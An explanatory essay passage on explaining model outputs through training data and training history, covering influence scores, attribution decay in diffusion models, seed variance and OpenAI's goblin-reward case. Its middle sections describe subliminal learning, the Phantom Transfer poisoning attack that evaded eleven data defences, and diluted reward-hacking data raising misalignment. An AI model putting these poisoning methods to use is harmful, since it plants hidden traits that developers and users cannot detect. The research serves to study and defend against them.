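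Scores can also be close to zero because a large dataset dilutes each example's effect. Suppose the model y = θx is fitted to a thousand points at x = 1, half with target 3 and half with target 1. Its output at x = 1 is their average, 2. Removing one point with target 3 lowers the output by about 0.001, and removing fifty lowers it by about 0.053. The fifty points' individual scores nearly add up to the effect of removing them together. By contrast, the scores of A and B add up to 0, although removing both lowers the output by 1.

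Data Shapley handles redundancy better because it also measures A's effect when B is missing, so it assigns 0.5 each to A and B and zero to C. Retraining on random subsets, as datamodels do, reveals redundancy only if some subsets leave out every copy. If each subset omits half the data, a quarter of them omit both A and B, but practically none omit every copy of a fact that appears a thousand times.

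One can also remove training examples in groups, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of examples. AIhub treats interactions between training examples as the same kind of problem as interactions between words, and describes SPEX and ProxySPEX as ways to search for the important interactions. A simpler option is to choose the groups in advance, such as all the pictures by one artist.

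### Attribution decay in image generators

*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) measures how much a picture generated by a diffusion model depends on any one part of the training data. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. Reusing the same noise with a different model shows how the picture would have changed.

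Their largest training set had 162,770 images, too many to retrain a model once without each image. Instead, they built a diffusion ensemble, in which they train several models independently on different parts of the data and average their predictions. To remove an image, they switch off every model that trained on it. The remaining models must still cover all the other images between them, so each image is used to train a different combination of models, and every combination has the same number of models.

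If each image is used to train two of four models, there are six possible pairs of models. Removing the image that models 1 and 2 trained on means dropping both models, which leaves models 3 and 4. Every other image has a different pair, so at least one of the remaining models trained on it. With twenty models and ten per image, there are 184,756 combinations, enough to give each image in the largest training set its own.

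The remaining ensemble was not trained on the removed image, so there is no influence to estimate. It differs slightly from the model that retraining would have produced because it has fewer members.

Dai and Gifford summarise the results for each picture by its counterfactual radius:

> counterfactual radius = largest distance between the picture and any version of it made without one unit of the data

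A unit can be one image, all the photographs of one person, or all the works of one artist. Distance was measured both in pixels and in content, using a network that compares what pictures show.

They trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law, which they call attribution decay. This happened for all three kinds of unit. In an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match to a generated picture was a 15th-century painting that may be by Robert Campin, and removing all of Campin's work changed the picture considerably. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match to a generated picture was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of his work left the picture largely the same.

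Pictures that don't change at all are much rarer, because with continuous pixel values, tiny numerical differences almost always alter something. Dai and Gifford therefore trained another ensemble on handwritten digits in pure black and white. Of the 3,731 pictures it generated, 14 (about 0.4%) stayed identical in every pixel whichever unit they removed. When they removed whole artists, pictures changed less as the training set grew, but this doesn't show that the pictures often stayed the same.

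Dai and Gifford tested whether the radius shrinks only because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. They divided a collection of digits into 96 units, so that each removal took the same share of the data at every dataset size. The radius still shrank as the dataset grew, which suggests that redundancy plays a part.

Dai and Gifford also checked the ensembles against ordinary retraining, because averaging several models could make an ensemble less sensitive to its data than a single model. They trained 1,282 diffusion models on digits, and the radius again fell when the training set grew from 256 images to 1,024. But this check used at most 1,024 small images, while some commercial models train on around a billion. Their conclusion that attribution is "practically impossible" for current models is therefore a plausible extrapolation. They also mention an exception, which is that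 large commercial models still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million pictures.

Attribution decay also makes similarity a poor guide. Suppose we attribute each generated picture to the training image it most resembles, then remove that image and generate the picture again. If the new picture still resembles the removed image most, the attribution was wrong, because the resemblance doesn't depend on having trained on it. Some attributions change for unrelated reasons, so Dai and Gifford correct for this by also removing random units:

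> false attribution rate = (share of matches that survive removing the matched unit) / (share that survive removing a random one)

If 60% survive the first kind of removal and 80% survive the second, the rate is 0.75. In the experiments, the rate rose with the size of the training set.

### Whether data can be responsible if removing it changes nothing

In the MIT News article *When AI art has no author* (Gordon, 2026), Dai argues that if removing a piece of data doesn't change the output, that piece didn't affect it. If this is true of every piece, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them.

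This is the but-for test, which fails when causes are redundant. Dai's reasoning implies that neither A nor B affected the output of the two-weight model, though each is at least part of a cause under Halpern's definitions. The experiments show that single images and artists often make little difference on their own, but they don't show that those images and artists contributed nothing.

Dai and Gifford's explanation supports this reply. They suspect that the features a model needs are repeated across its training set, so the rest of the data can replace whatever is missing. They add that one could always attribute a picture correctly by treating the whole training set as one unit. How small a group can be before attribution fails is still an open question, but their results indicate that the group must usually be larger than one artist's work.

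However, overdetermination doesn't show that any particular artist was responsible. Her work might be redundant, like A, or irrelevant, like C. To find out which, one would have to remove similar work by other artists too and see whether hers then makes a difference.

The effect of removing an artist's work also depends on whether one imagines deleting the files from the dataset or the work never having existed. The artist Sarp Kerem Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asks whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if all of Hockney's work were missing from its data. Dai replies that the case is speculative, but that the model could if the data contained traces of the painting. Yavuz gives parodies and glimpses of it as examples. Those traces would not exist if Hockney had never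 painted the original, and an artist who wants credit may care more about that case. Dai finds it "sort of ironic" that, for anyone who regards training on people's data as infringement, training on more of it makes the output less infringing.

### Scores for categories of documents

Language models raise the same problem, and one response is to score whole categories of text. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, did this for OLMo3-7B, a language model whose developers published its training data. They considered scores for single documents too noisy to show which kinds of text support an ability. An automatic classifier had sorted the web documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, which makes 576 categories, such as literature in question-and-answer form. The researchers took up to 10,000 documents from each, about 5.7 million in all, and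 computed

> category score = average influence of its sampled documents on the questions in a benchmark

The experiments used four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of the exam collection MMLU test knowledge of social science and of STEM subjects.

SocialIQA's 576 scores had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those of any other benchmark, while the other three had profiles much more similar to each other. Literature and social life scored positively for SocialIQA and negatively for the other three, which relied more on documentation and technical writing. So the profile for social science knowledge was closer to the one for scientific reasoning than to the one for social reasoning. Oddly, the highest-scoring category for SocialIQA was literature in the format of customer support.

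These scores describe the average document in a category. A category with few documents can have a high score and still contribute little to the model, because the researchers sampled categories equally instead of in proportion to their size.

Matlin and colleagues tested the scores with unlearning, which adjusts a trained model's weights to make it worse at chosen documents. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones. On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents clearly caused a larger drop in accuracy. *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), by Ai2, the institute that developed the model, gives the example of literature, the topic most closely tied to social reasoning. The evidence was weak for STEM knowledge, and there was no clear effect for social science. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the influential documents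 did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones.

Even the SocialIQA result is only partial evidence about the training data. The influential documents are those whose gradients point the same way as the benchmark's, and unlearning moves the weights against those gradients, so accuracy should drop somewhat. A model trained without those documents might still have been just as good at social reasoning, because it could have learned the same things from other documents. *Position* (2026), a paper on what "machine unlearning" should mean, adds that tests of a model's outputs alone can't establish that the documents' influence is gone, because it may persist in more general abilities.

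### Scores for concepts

One can also change the measurement. The usual measurement is the model's loss on one answer, and the training examples that most influence it often just share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil":

> measurement = v · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of activations in one layer for the input x, and v is the concept's direction. One way to find v is to train a simple classifier to distinguish activations on evil text from activations on ordinary text. The influence formula stays the same, except that the gradient of this measurement replaces the usual gradient.

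Two further simplifications avoid gradients altogether:

> projection difference = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]
>
> vector filter = v · a(training response)

If a training example contains an evil response much like the one the model would have given anyway, training on it teaches the model little. The projection difference is then close to zero, but the vector filter still gives a high score. The vector filter is faster, however, taking 57 seconds for 1,000 training examples, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference and 1,170 seconds for the full method.

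Kowal and colleagues tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half flawed ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another model rate how evil the answers were. Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets, and the faster methods often did about as well as ordinary influence functions.

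This is stronger evidence than unlearning because it involves real retraining. It also tests the removed examples together, so it detects an effect even if they are redundant with each other. But the user has to know which concept to look for, and the method finds only data linked to that concept in the model's activations.

### Properties that occur together

A group of documents that clearly matters to an output may matter because of a property other than the one that defines the group. For example, sentences stating that Warsaw is the capital of Poland also mention Poland, and many have the same form as sentences about other capitals. Any of these properties could give them a high score.

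Sindlinger and colleagues addressed this in their November 2026 test of models trained with and without the sentences that had a chosen property. To separate that property from everything else in a question, they ranked training sentences by a contrast:

> contrast = influence on the correct sentence − influence on an incorrect one

For example, the correct sentence might be "The boy hurt himself" and the incorrect one "The boy hurt herself". Anything that raises the probability of both sentences equally cancels out. Many of the highest-scoring sentences had only a related property.

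This could be a failure of the scores, or the related sentences might really have helped. Sindlinger and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed every example of constructions such as "a beautiful five days", and models still learned them, apparently from related constructions. In a concurrent study of 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did. So at least some indirect evidence affects what a model learns, and a method that found only direct examples would miss it.

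A more direct way to separate two properties is to change one and leave the other alone. *Rewriting History* (2025) gives a procedure for rewriting pretraining documents, training on the new versions and measuring what changes. One of its case studies is about how learned facts depend on which terms appear together in a document. A researcher can rewrite a document to mention Warsaw but not Poland and keep the rest the same, whereas deleting the document removes all its properties at once.

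### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Rewriting a training example can also change an output that removing the example would not. In the two-weight model, changing A's target from 2 to 4 makes it conflict with B, whose target is still 2. The weights end at (1.5, 1.5), a compromise between the two targets, and the output on (1,0) rises from 1 to 1.5.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, a study from September 2026, found something similar in four language models. They looked at abstention, meaning that a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention. One example near the top asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response explained that a fictional character doesn't have one. They then changed 2.5% of the data in one of three ways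 and retrained each model with the examples in the same order:

| Change to the influential examples | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|
| Delete them | Weak and inconsistent, sometimes opposite to the prediction |
| Double their weight | Weak and inconsistent, sometimes opposite to the prediction |
| Rewrite their responses to decline, or to answer | Consistently up when rewritten to decline, and down when rewritten to answer |

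Rewriting influential examples also had more effect than rewriting random ones, so the ranking did identify useful places to intervene. But Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting gives an example a new gradient, so it doesn't test what the influence function predicts. Similarly, the rise to 1.5 shows what the altered version of A does, but not how much the original contributed to the output of 1. An engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour can rely on the rewriting result, but explaining that behaviour requires the deletion result, which gives little support to the scores.

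### Traits in data that look harmless

Sometimes no training example has any visible connection to the output. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a favourite animal, generates data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on the lists acquires the trait. According to Nature Asia, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

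The two-weight model shows how this can happen. Take a base model with weights (0,0) and train it to output 2 on (1,0), which is the trait. This changes only θ1, so the teacher has weights (2,0). Its output on (1,1) is also 2. Now train a student on this one output:

- A student that starts from the base model, (0,0), ends at (1,1). Its output on (1,0) rises from 0 to 1, halfway to the teacher's.
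- A student that starts from (0,4) ends at (−1,3). Its output on (1,0) falls from 0 to −1, further from the teacher's.

The training example pairs (1,1) with 2, so it is identical to example A. Nobody could find the trait by inspecting it, because what it teaches depends on where the student starts. For a student that starts from the base model, one small step on the teacher's output for any input (x1, x2) changes the student's output on (1,0) by

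> 4 · step size · x1²

which is never negative. Anthropic's account of the research describes a more general theorem: one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher. The effect did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both come from the same earlier model.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filtering missed some meaningful references to the trait. Cloud, one of the researchers, replied that even the model that produced the numbers can't pick out the ones associated with a trait better than chance, according to Scientific American. The objection is doubtful for a better reason, which is that the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model, and a meaningful hint should work on other models too.

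The signal can be concentrated in part of the data. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues trace it to divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. These make up about 5–18% of the data and are usually enough to control the transfer. Paraphrasing the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppresses the transfer.

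In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of random numbers without using a teacher model. They estimated how much each number made a model more likely to name a particular animal, such as the elephant, as its favourite. When they trained again and left selected numbers out of the loss, the model's stated favourite changed. The results are preliminary, but they show that many small influences can add up to a visible effect. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between random seeds for the same training procedure, so a number's effect doesn't depend on the number alone.

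*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case to explain, an attack that adapts subliminal learning to hide a trait in an ordinary-looking dataset. The attack works whichever model generates the data and whichever model trains on them, so shared starting weights can't explain it. It also survived 11 defences that alter or filter the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

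The datasets did contain some hints. One that promoted Stalin, for instance, repeatedly mentioned "forging ahead" and crushing dissent. But a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, presents evidence that the attack doesn't work because of these overt examples. How the trait is transmitted is still unclear.

It may still be possible to find out what a model learns from such a dataset. In *GhostBusters*, a post from November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda introduce GradDiff, a method that identifies the hidden trait in Phantom Transfer data without prior information about what to look for. They note that asking a language model to read the documents can work well when the behaviour is obvious from them, but is much harder when the signal is subtle and spread over the dataset. Their testbed has both poisoned and clean data, but someone checking a real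 dataset may have no clean version to compare it with. The problem can also arise without a deliberate attack. They cite experiments by Conmy in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed from one model to another through training data, even after the documents that obviously showed the trait were filtered out.

Checking a dataset on its own may also not be enough, because its effect can depend on what else the model trains on. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking, each with a prompt stating that the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, close to its rate before fine-tuning. When these examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest were clean examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate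 rose to 16% with the grading-script prompt but didn't change with the ordinary one.

Their explanation fits the two-weight model. Let x1 indicate that the task is present and x2 that the special prompt is present. The poisoned example, A, has both present and a target of 2. Suppose that training attributes the 2 to the task whenever the data allow it. Training on A alone then gives the weights (2,0), so the output for the special prompt without the task, (0,1), is 0. Adding a clean example that pairs (1,0) with 0 forces the task's weight to 0, so the weights become (0,2) and the output on (0,1) rises to 2. Training on either example alone gives an output of 0 on (0,1), so removing either one from the pair lowers the output by 2. The two separate effects add up to 4, twice the output being explained.

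## Explaining an output by how the model was optimised

The last example assumed that training attributes the output to the task whenever the data allow. Gradient descent from (0,0) would instead have split the 2 equally between the task and the special prompt. The training procedure is therefore a separate cause of the output, and one can intervene on it without changing the data.

With the original training set, the simplest such intervention is to change the starting weights:

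| Starting weights | Final weights | Final loss | Output on (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1.5 |
| (2,0) | (2,0) | 0 | 2 |

All three models fit the data perfectly. Each update moves both weights by the same amount, which leaves the gap between them as it was at the start. It follows that

> output on (1,0) = 1 + (starting θ1 − starting θ2)/2

A formula that gives the model's output for every possible starting point of training meets Woodward's conditions for an explanation. Nobody has such a formula for a large network, so researchers have to change the training procedure and train again to see how the output changes.

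### Branching a training run

Besides the starting weights, one can change the order of the data, the reward or loss, and the hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the step size. One can also change the optimiser state, the numbers that an optimiser carries from one step to the next, such as momentum (a running average of past slopes).

Many studies change several of these at once and report a single improvement. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of how a run's history affects its result, recommend a paired design that isolates one factor:

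1. Train to a chosen step and save everything that affects what happens next, including the weights, the optimiser state, the place in the data order and the state of the random number generators.
2. Make two copies and change one factor in one of them.
3. Train both on the same examples in the same order for a while, then compare their outputs.
4. Continue both to the end of training and compare them again.
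5. Repeat with other seeds and average the differences within pairs.

Suppose we train the two-weight model from (0,0) with momentum. At each step, the new running average is half the old one plus half the current slope, and each weight moves by 0.05 times this average. After two steps, both weights are 0.46. We then split the run into two copies and reset the average to 0 in one of them. One step later, the output on (1,0) is 0.698 without the reset and 0.568 with it. Both copies eventually converge to (1,1), so the reset changes the output by 0.13 at that step but does not change the final output.

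The right length for the early comparison depends on the factor. If the optimiser keeps a share β of its running average at each step, the influence of an old slope halves every log 0.5 / log β steps, or about 7 steps for β = 0.9, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest holding the data fixed for one or two of these half-lives.

To test the effect of order, one trains both copies on the same batches but shuffles them in one copy. In the two-weight model, the example that comes last has more influence. Suppose A has a target of 2 and B a target of 4, and the model is trained once on each with a step size of 0.125. Each update moves θ1 + θ2 halfway to the example's target. With A first, the sum goes from 0 to 1 to 2.5, and the output on (1,0) is 1.25. With B first, the sum goes from 0 to 2 and stays there, and the output is 1.

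Using the same seed for both copies removes variation that would otherwise hide the effect. Starting θ1 higher by 0.5 raises the output by 0.25 from any of the three starts in the table. With different seeds, the two copies might start from different rows, and the apparent effect could range from −0.75 to +1.25.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend at least five seeds for small experiments and three for those that need a lot of compute. They also point out that failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none. To show that any difference is negligible, researchers have to decide beforehand which effect sizes count as negligible and show that the confidence interval lies within that range. Their survey proposes this protocol but doesn't report results from it, so it doesn't show how large most of these effects are.

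### Slopes with respect to the settings

Branching tests one change at a time. The backward calculation that MAGIC uses for training examples can also give the slope of the output with respect to any continuous training setting. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* calls these slopes metagradients. If each training step has its own step size, a single backward calculation gives the slope for every step size.

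For the two-weight model, we can find some of these slopes by hand. The output on (1,0) rises by half of any increase in the starting value of θ1, and falls by half of any increase in that of θ2. After three steps from (0,0) with step size η, the output is

> 1 − (1 − 8η)³

At a step size of η = 0.05, the slope of the output with respect to η is 24 · 0.6² = 8.64. Increasing the step size to 0.06 should therefore raise the output by 0.086, but the actual rise is 0.075. Once training has converged, the slope is zero because the step size no longer affects the output.

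A random seed or a choice between two architectures has no slope, because there are no values between the options. Even for continuous settings, standard training often gives infinite or useless slopes. For a small image classifier, widening the network, normalising activations before the nonlinear step instead of after it, and scaling down the final outputs made training smoother. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. Following the slopes also produced a schedule of step sizes that did as well as one from an ordinary search. This is good evidence that the slopes are informative for that classifier, though it doesn't test whether they can explain a particular output.

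### How much the seed changes

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured several sources of randomness separately in diffusion models. They scored each model with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares 50,000 generated pictures with real ones as a group. Lower scores are better. In the main experiment, they trained the same design 25 times and generated ten sets of pictures from each model. They then trained further models in which only one source of randomness varied:

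| What varies | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| Everything random in training | 0.438 |
| Only the noise that training adds to the pictures | 0.336 |
| Only the starting weights | 0.294 |
| Only the data order | 0.221 |
| Only rounding differences between runs | 0.047 |
| Only the noise used to generate pictures from a finished model | 0.137 |

The variation between training runs was small, at about 1.3% of the average score of 34.74. But it was 3.2 times the variation from generating new pictures, which is the only kind researchers usually report. It also stayed at 1–2% in larger models and with longer training. Changing the data order mostly made little difference but occasionally produced a bad run.

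If the three main sources acted independently, their variances would add, and the standard deviation with all of them varying would be 0.50 instead of 0.44. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the sources' effects overlap. However, a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs is uncertain by about 14%, so the difference could be due to chance.

These figures give little information about any single picture. Dufour and colleagues cite earlier work in which independently trained diffusion models turned the same starting noise into nearly the same picture. The training seed could therefore change the score without changing what a given picture shows.

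In language models, average scores can hide large differences between individual answers. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained Pythia models of five sizes, with up to 410 million weights, using nine new seeds for each size in addition to the original run. Average accuracy hardly varied, except in two runs of the largest model, whose training loss had spiked. To compare individual answers, they used Cohen's kappa:

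> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was about 0.5 between models that differed only in their seed. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, two models give the same answer about 62.5% of the time. For small models like these, the seed is therefore a plausible part of the explanation for many individual answers. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the data order, so these results don't show which was responsible.

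The seed also matters more for some words than for others. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared next-token probabilities from Pythia models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though all of them were still improving. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. Predictions of rare words and content words depended much more on the seed than predictions of frequent words and function words such as "the", which were fairly stable. The seed is therefore a larger part of the explanation when a model produces an unusual name than when it produces "the".

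*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the effects of starting weights and data order on the loss of a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. Each figure comes from five runs, too few to make the differences between them meaningful. But the results suggest that either source alone produces most of the variation, so fixing one would not make training much more predictable.

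The seed can also determine whether another intervention appears to work. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), researchers trained a model with 3 billion weights on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text. This raised its average benchmark score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with each of three seeds. But the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a researcher with only one run could have concluded either that the training harmed grammar or that it helped. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports much less consistent results for smaller models and several languages, with large differences between three runs of the same setup.

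### When training forgets its starting point

Training can remove the effect of the starting weights. Suppose we add 0.1·(θ1² + θ2²) to the loss of the two-weight model, a penalty on large weights known as L2 regularisation. With a step size of 0.05, the gap between the weights now shrinks by 1% at every step, so it halves about every 69 steps. All three starts in the first table eventually lead to the same output, 0.98, which is slightly below 1 because the penalty also pulls the weights towards zero.

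Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested this in image classifiers by multiplying the random starting weights by different amounts. With plain gradient descent on batches of 128 examples and a low step size, test accuracy averaged over ten seeds was 85.0% at the best scale and 58.6% at the worst, although every model fitted at least 99.5% of its training examples. The gap was nearly the same after 5,000 passes over the data as after 300. Fitting the data and training for longer are therefore not enough to erase the effect of the starting weights.

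Other choices did erase it:

| Training procedure, batches of 128 | Spread in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, step size 0.001 | 26.5 |
| The same, step size 0.01 | 23.8 |
| The same, step size 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Step size 0.01 with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 |
| A well-tuned standard recipe | 0.0 |

Smaller batches also reduced the effect of the starting point, especially with larger step sizes. Das and colleagues attribute this pattern to the total regularisation accumulated during training, rather than the number of passes over the data. For a penalty of strength λ, the total is λ times the sum of the step sizes. For plain gradient descent, it is the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size, which is why the effect of the starting point lasts so long with small step sizes and large batches.

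Adam, which like AdamW sets a separate step size for each weight, largely erased the effect here without any penalty. It wouldn't in the two-weight model, because both weights always have the same slope and so get the same step. Whether the starting weights still affect the trained model therefore depends on the model as well as the optimiser.

A spread of zero also shows only that the scale of the starting weights no longer affects average accuracy. The models may still disagree on individual pictures, as the Pythia models gave different answers despite similar average scores.

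Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how a tiny change affects a single training run. They copied a partly trained image classifier, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches with the same random numbers. To see whether the copies had reached different solutions, they measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. Changing a single weight at the very start of training produced a large barrier. The same kind of change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights to produce a barrier.

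Two solutions with no loss barrier between them can still differ in ways that matter for explaining an output. In the two-weight model, every point on the line between the weights (1,1) and (2,0) fits the data perfectly, so there is no barrier, but the two solutions give different outputs on the input (1,0).

In these experiments, Adam and penalties on large weights made runs more sensitive to small changes, although in the previous study they reduced the effect of the starting scale. Both results can hold because a procedure can reach the same accuracy from every start but a different solution each time. Fine-tuning pretrained models was much more stable, but more pretraining didn't always help. On two language tasks, the most heavily pretrained BERT model was the least stable.

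This sensitivity limits what one pair of runs can explain. If resetting the momentum at step 10 changes a model's answer, the reset caused the change in that run, but changing one arbitrary weight might have changed the answer too. Showing that momentum in particular matters requires a consistent effect across several seeds, ideally one larger than that of an arbitrary change of the same size.

### Leftover structures and training history

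The two-weight model that started with weights (1, 0) ends with weights (1.5, 0.5). These final weights explain why its output on the input (1, 0) is 1.5. But the final weights and the data are not enough to explain why θ1 is larger than θ2, because that difference is left over from the start of training.

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that researchers who look only at finished models can mistake structures with no function for functional ones. Some of these structures may have been useful early in training and then lost their function, like the human tailbone. Others may be side effects that never had a function.

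One of her examples, in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), is a kind of neuron in image classifiers that responds strongly to only one class, such as cats. Classifiers perform better if researchers prevent these neurons from forming during training, which shows that a classifier doesn't need them. But a model that has already developed them may still use them to recognise a cat, so they could be part of a correct explanation of its output.

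According to Saphra, ablating a component in the finished model doesn't reliably show whether the component has a function or whether it was needed during training. A structure that no longer has a function may still be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it causes damage. A structure that the finished model can do without may also have been essential for learning something else.

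Saphra, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, applies this argument to attention heads that link words by grammar, for example a verb to its subject. The evidence that language models need these heads comes from several kinds of study:

- Removing such heads from a finished model harms it more than removing other heads.
- Among 25 finished models with different seeds, those with more grammatical attention were not noticeably better at grammar.
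- During training, grammatical attention appeared suddenly after about 20,000 steps, and performance on grammar tests jumped soon afterwards.
- When researchers suppressed grammatical attention throughout training, the model remained poor at grammar. When they promoted it, both the attention and the grammatical ability appeared earlier.

The last result is the strongest because it comes from an intervention on training. Suppressing the attention could have harmed grammar in some other way, but the earlier improvement when researchers promoted it makes this less likely. Without the training history, the first two results would have seemed to conflict.

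Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can also help rule out alternative explanations. Saphra and her colleagues found that fine-tuned text classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently. One alternative explanation was that the runs in one cluster were slower and might have joined the other with more training. Checkpoints showed that some runs did move to the better cluster, but models at the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it as training continued.

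Checkpoints alone can't show what would have happened if training had gone differently, and Saphra concedes in the original essay that causal claims need interventions. Saphra also accepts that a finished model is enough to support simpler claims, such as that a certain neuron responds to a certain property. This division seems right, since the final weights are enough to explain how a model computed its output, while explaining why training produced those weights requires the training history. But companies rarely release checkpoints of large models, and researchers even more rarely have multiple training runs to compare.

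Checkpoints also leave gaps between them, which researchers have to fill with approximations. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score a batch of training text by how much closer its update brings the weights to their final values:

> contribution = (squared distance before the update) − (squared distance after it)

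A single text's contribution is estimated from checkpoints. In 18 training runs of Pythia models, literature tended to contribute more early in training, and text about science and technology more later. In a small model where the exact contributions could be calculated, their rank correlation with the estimates was 0.95 after 100,000 steps but only 0.59 after 1,000, so the estimates are least accurate early in training, when small changes can matter most. The measure also takes the final weights as given, so it can't explain why training produced those weights rather than others.

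### Why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins

In November 2025, OpenAI checked whether ChatGPT had picked up verbal habits and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in its answers since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Both words appeared mostly in metaphors. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced it to a reward.

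The first clue was that the words appeared unusually often in responses from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT then offered, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions could explain part of this difference, but not why the words were becoming more common from one model to the next.

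OpenAI therefore looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces outputs, called rollouts, and a reward scores them. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the rollouts with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

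Even a small preference of this kind can have a large effect over time. Suppose a model uses a creature word with probability p, and using one raises its reward by d on average. The average reward then includes a term p·d, so training increases p whenever d is positive.

Comparing rollouts for the same task rules out the explanation that tasks involving more goblins also earn higher rewards. But rollouts that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways too, and the reward may have favoured those. A direct test would replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, change nothing else, and score the rollout again. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

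The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet the words also spread to answers without them. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The two-weight model behaves similarly. Let x1 indicate that there is a question to answer, and x2 that the Nerdy instructions are present. Training the weights from (0,0) on only the input (1,1) also raises the output on (1,0), where the instructions are absent. The output on (1,0) is always half the output on (1,1), so both rise by the same proportion. This spread was not needed to fit the training data, since the weights (0,2) would have fitted it equally well and confined the behaviour to the Nerdy personality.

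Later training probably spread the habit further. OpenAI used some rollouts as fine-tuning examples, which would have made the model more likely to produce the same words. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found similar habits with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

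OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception where the creatures are clearly relevant.

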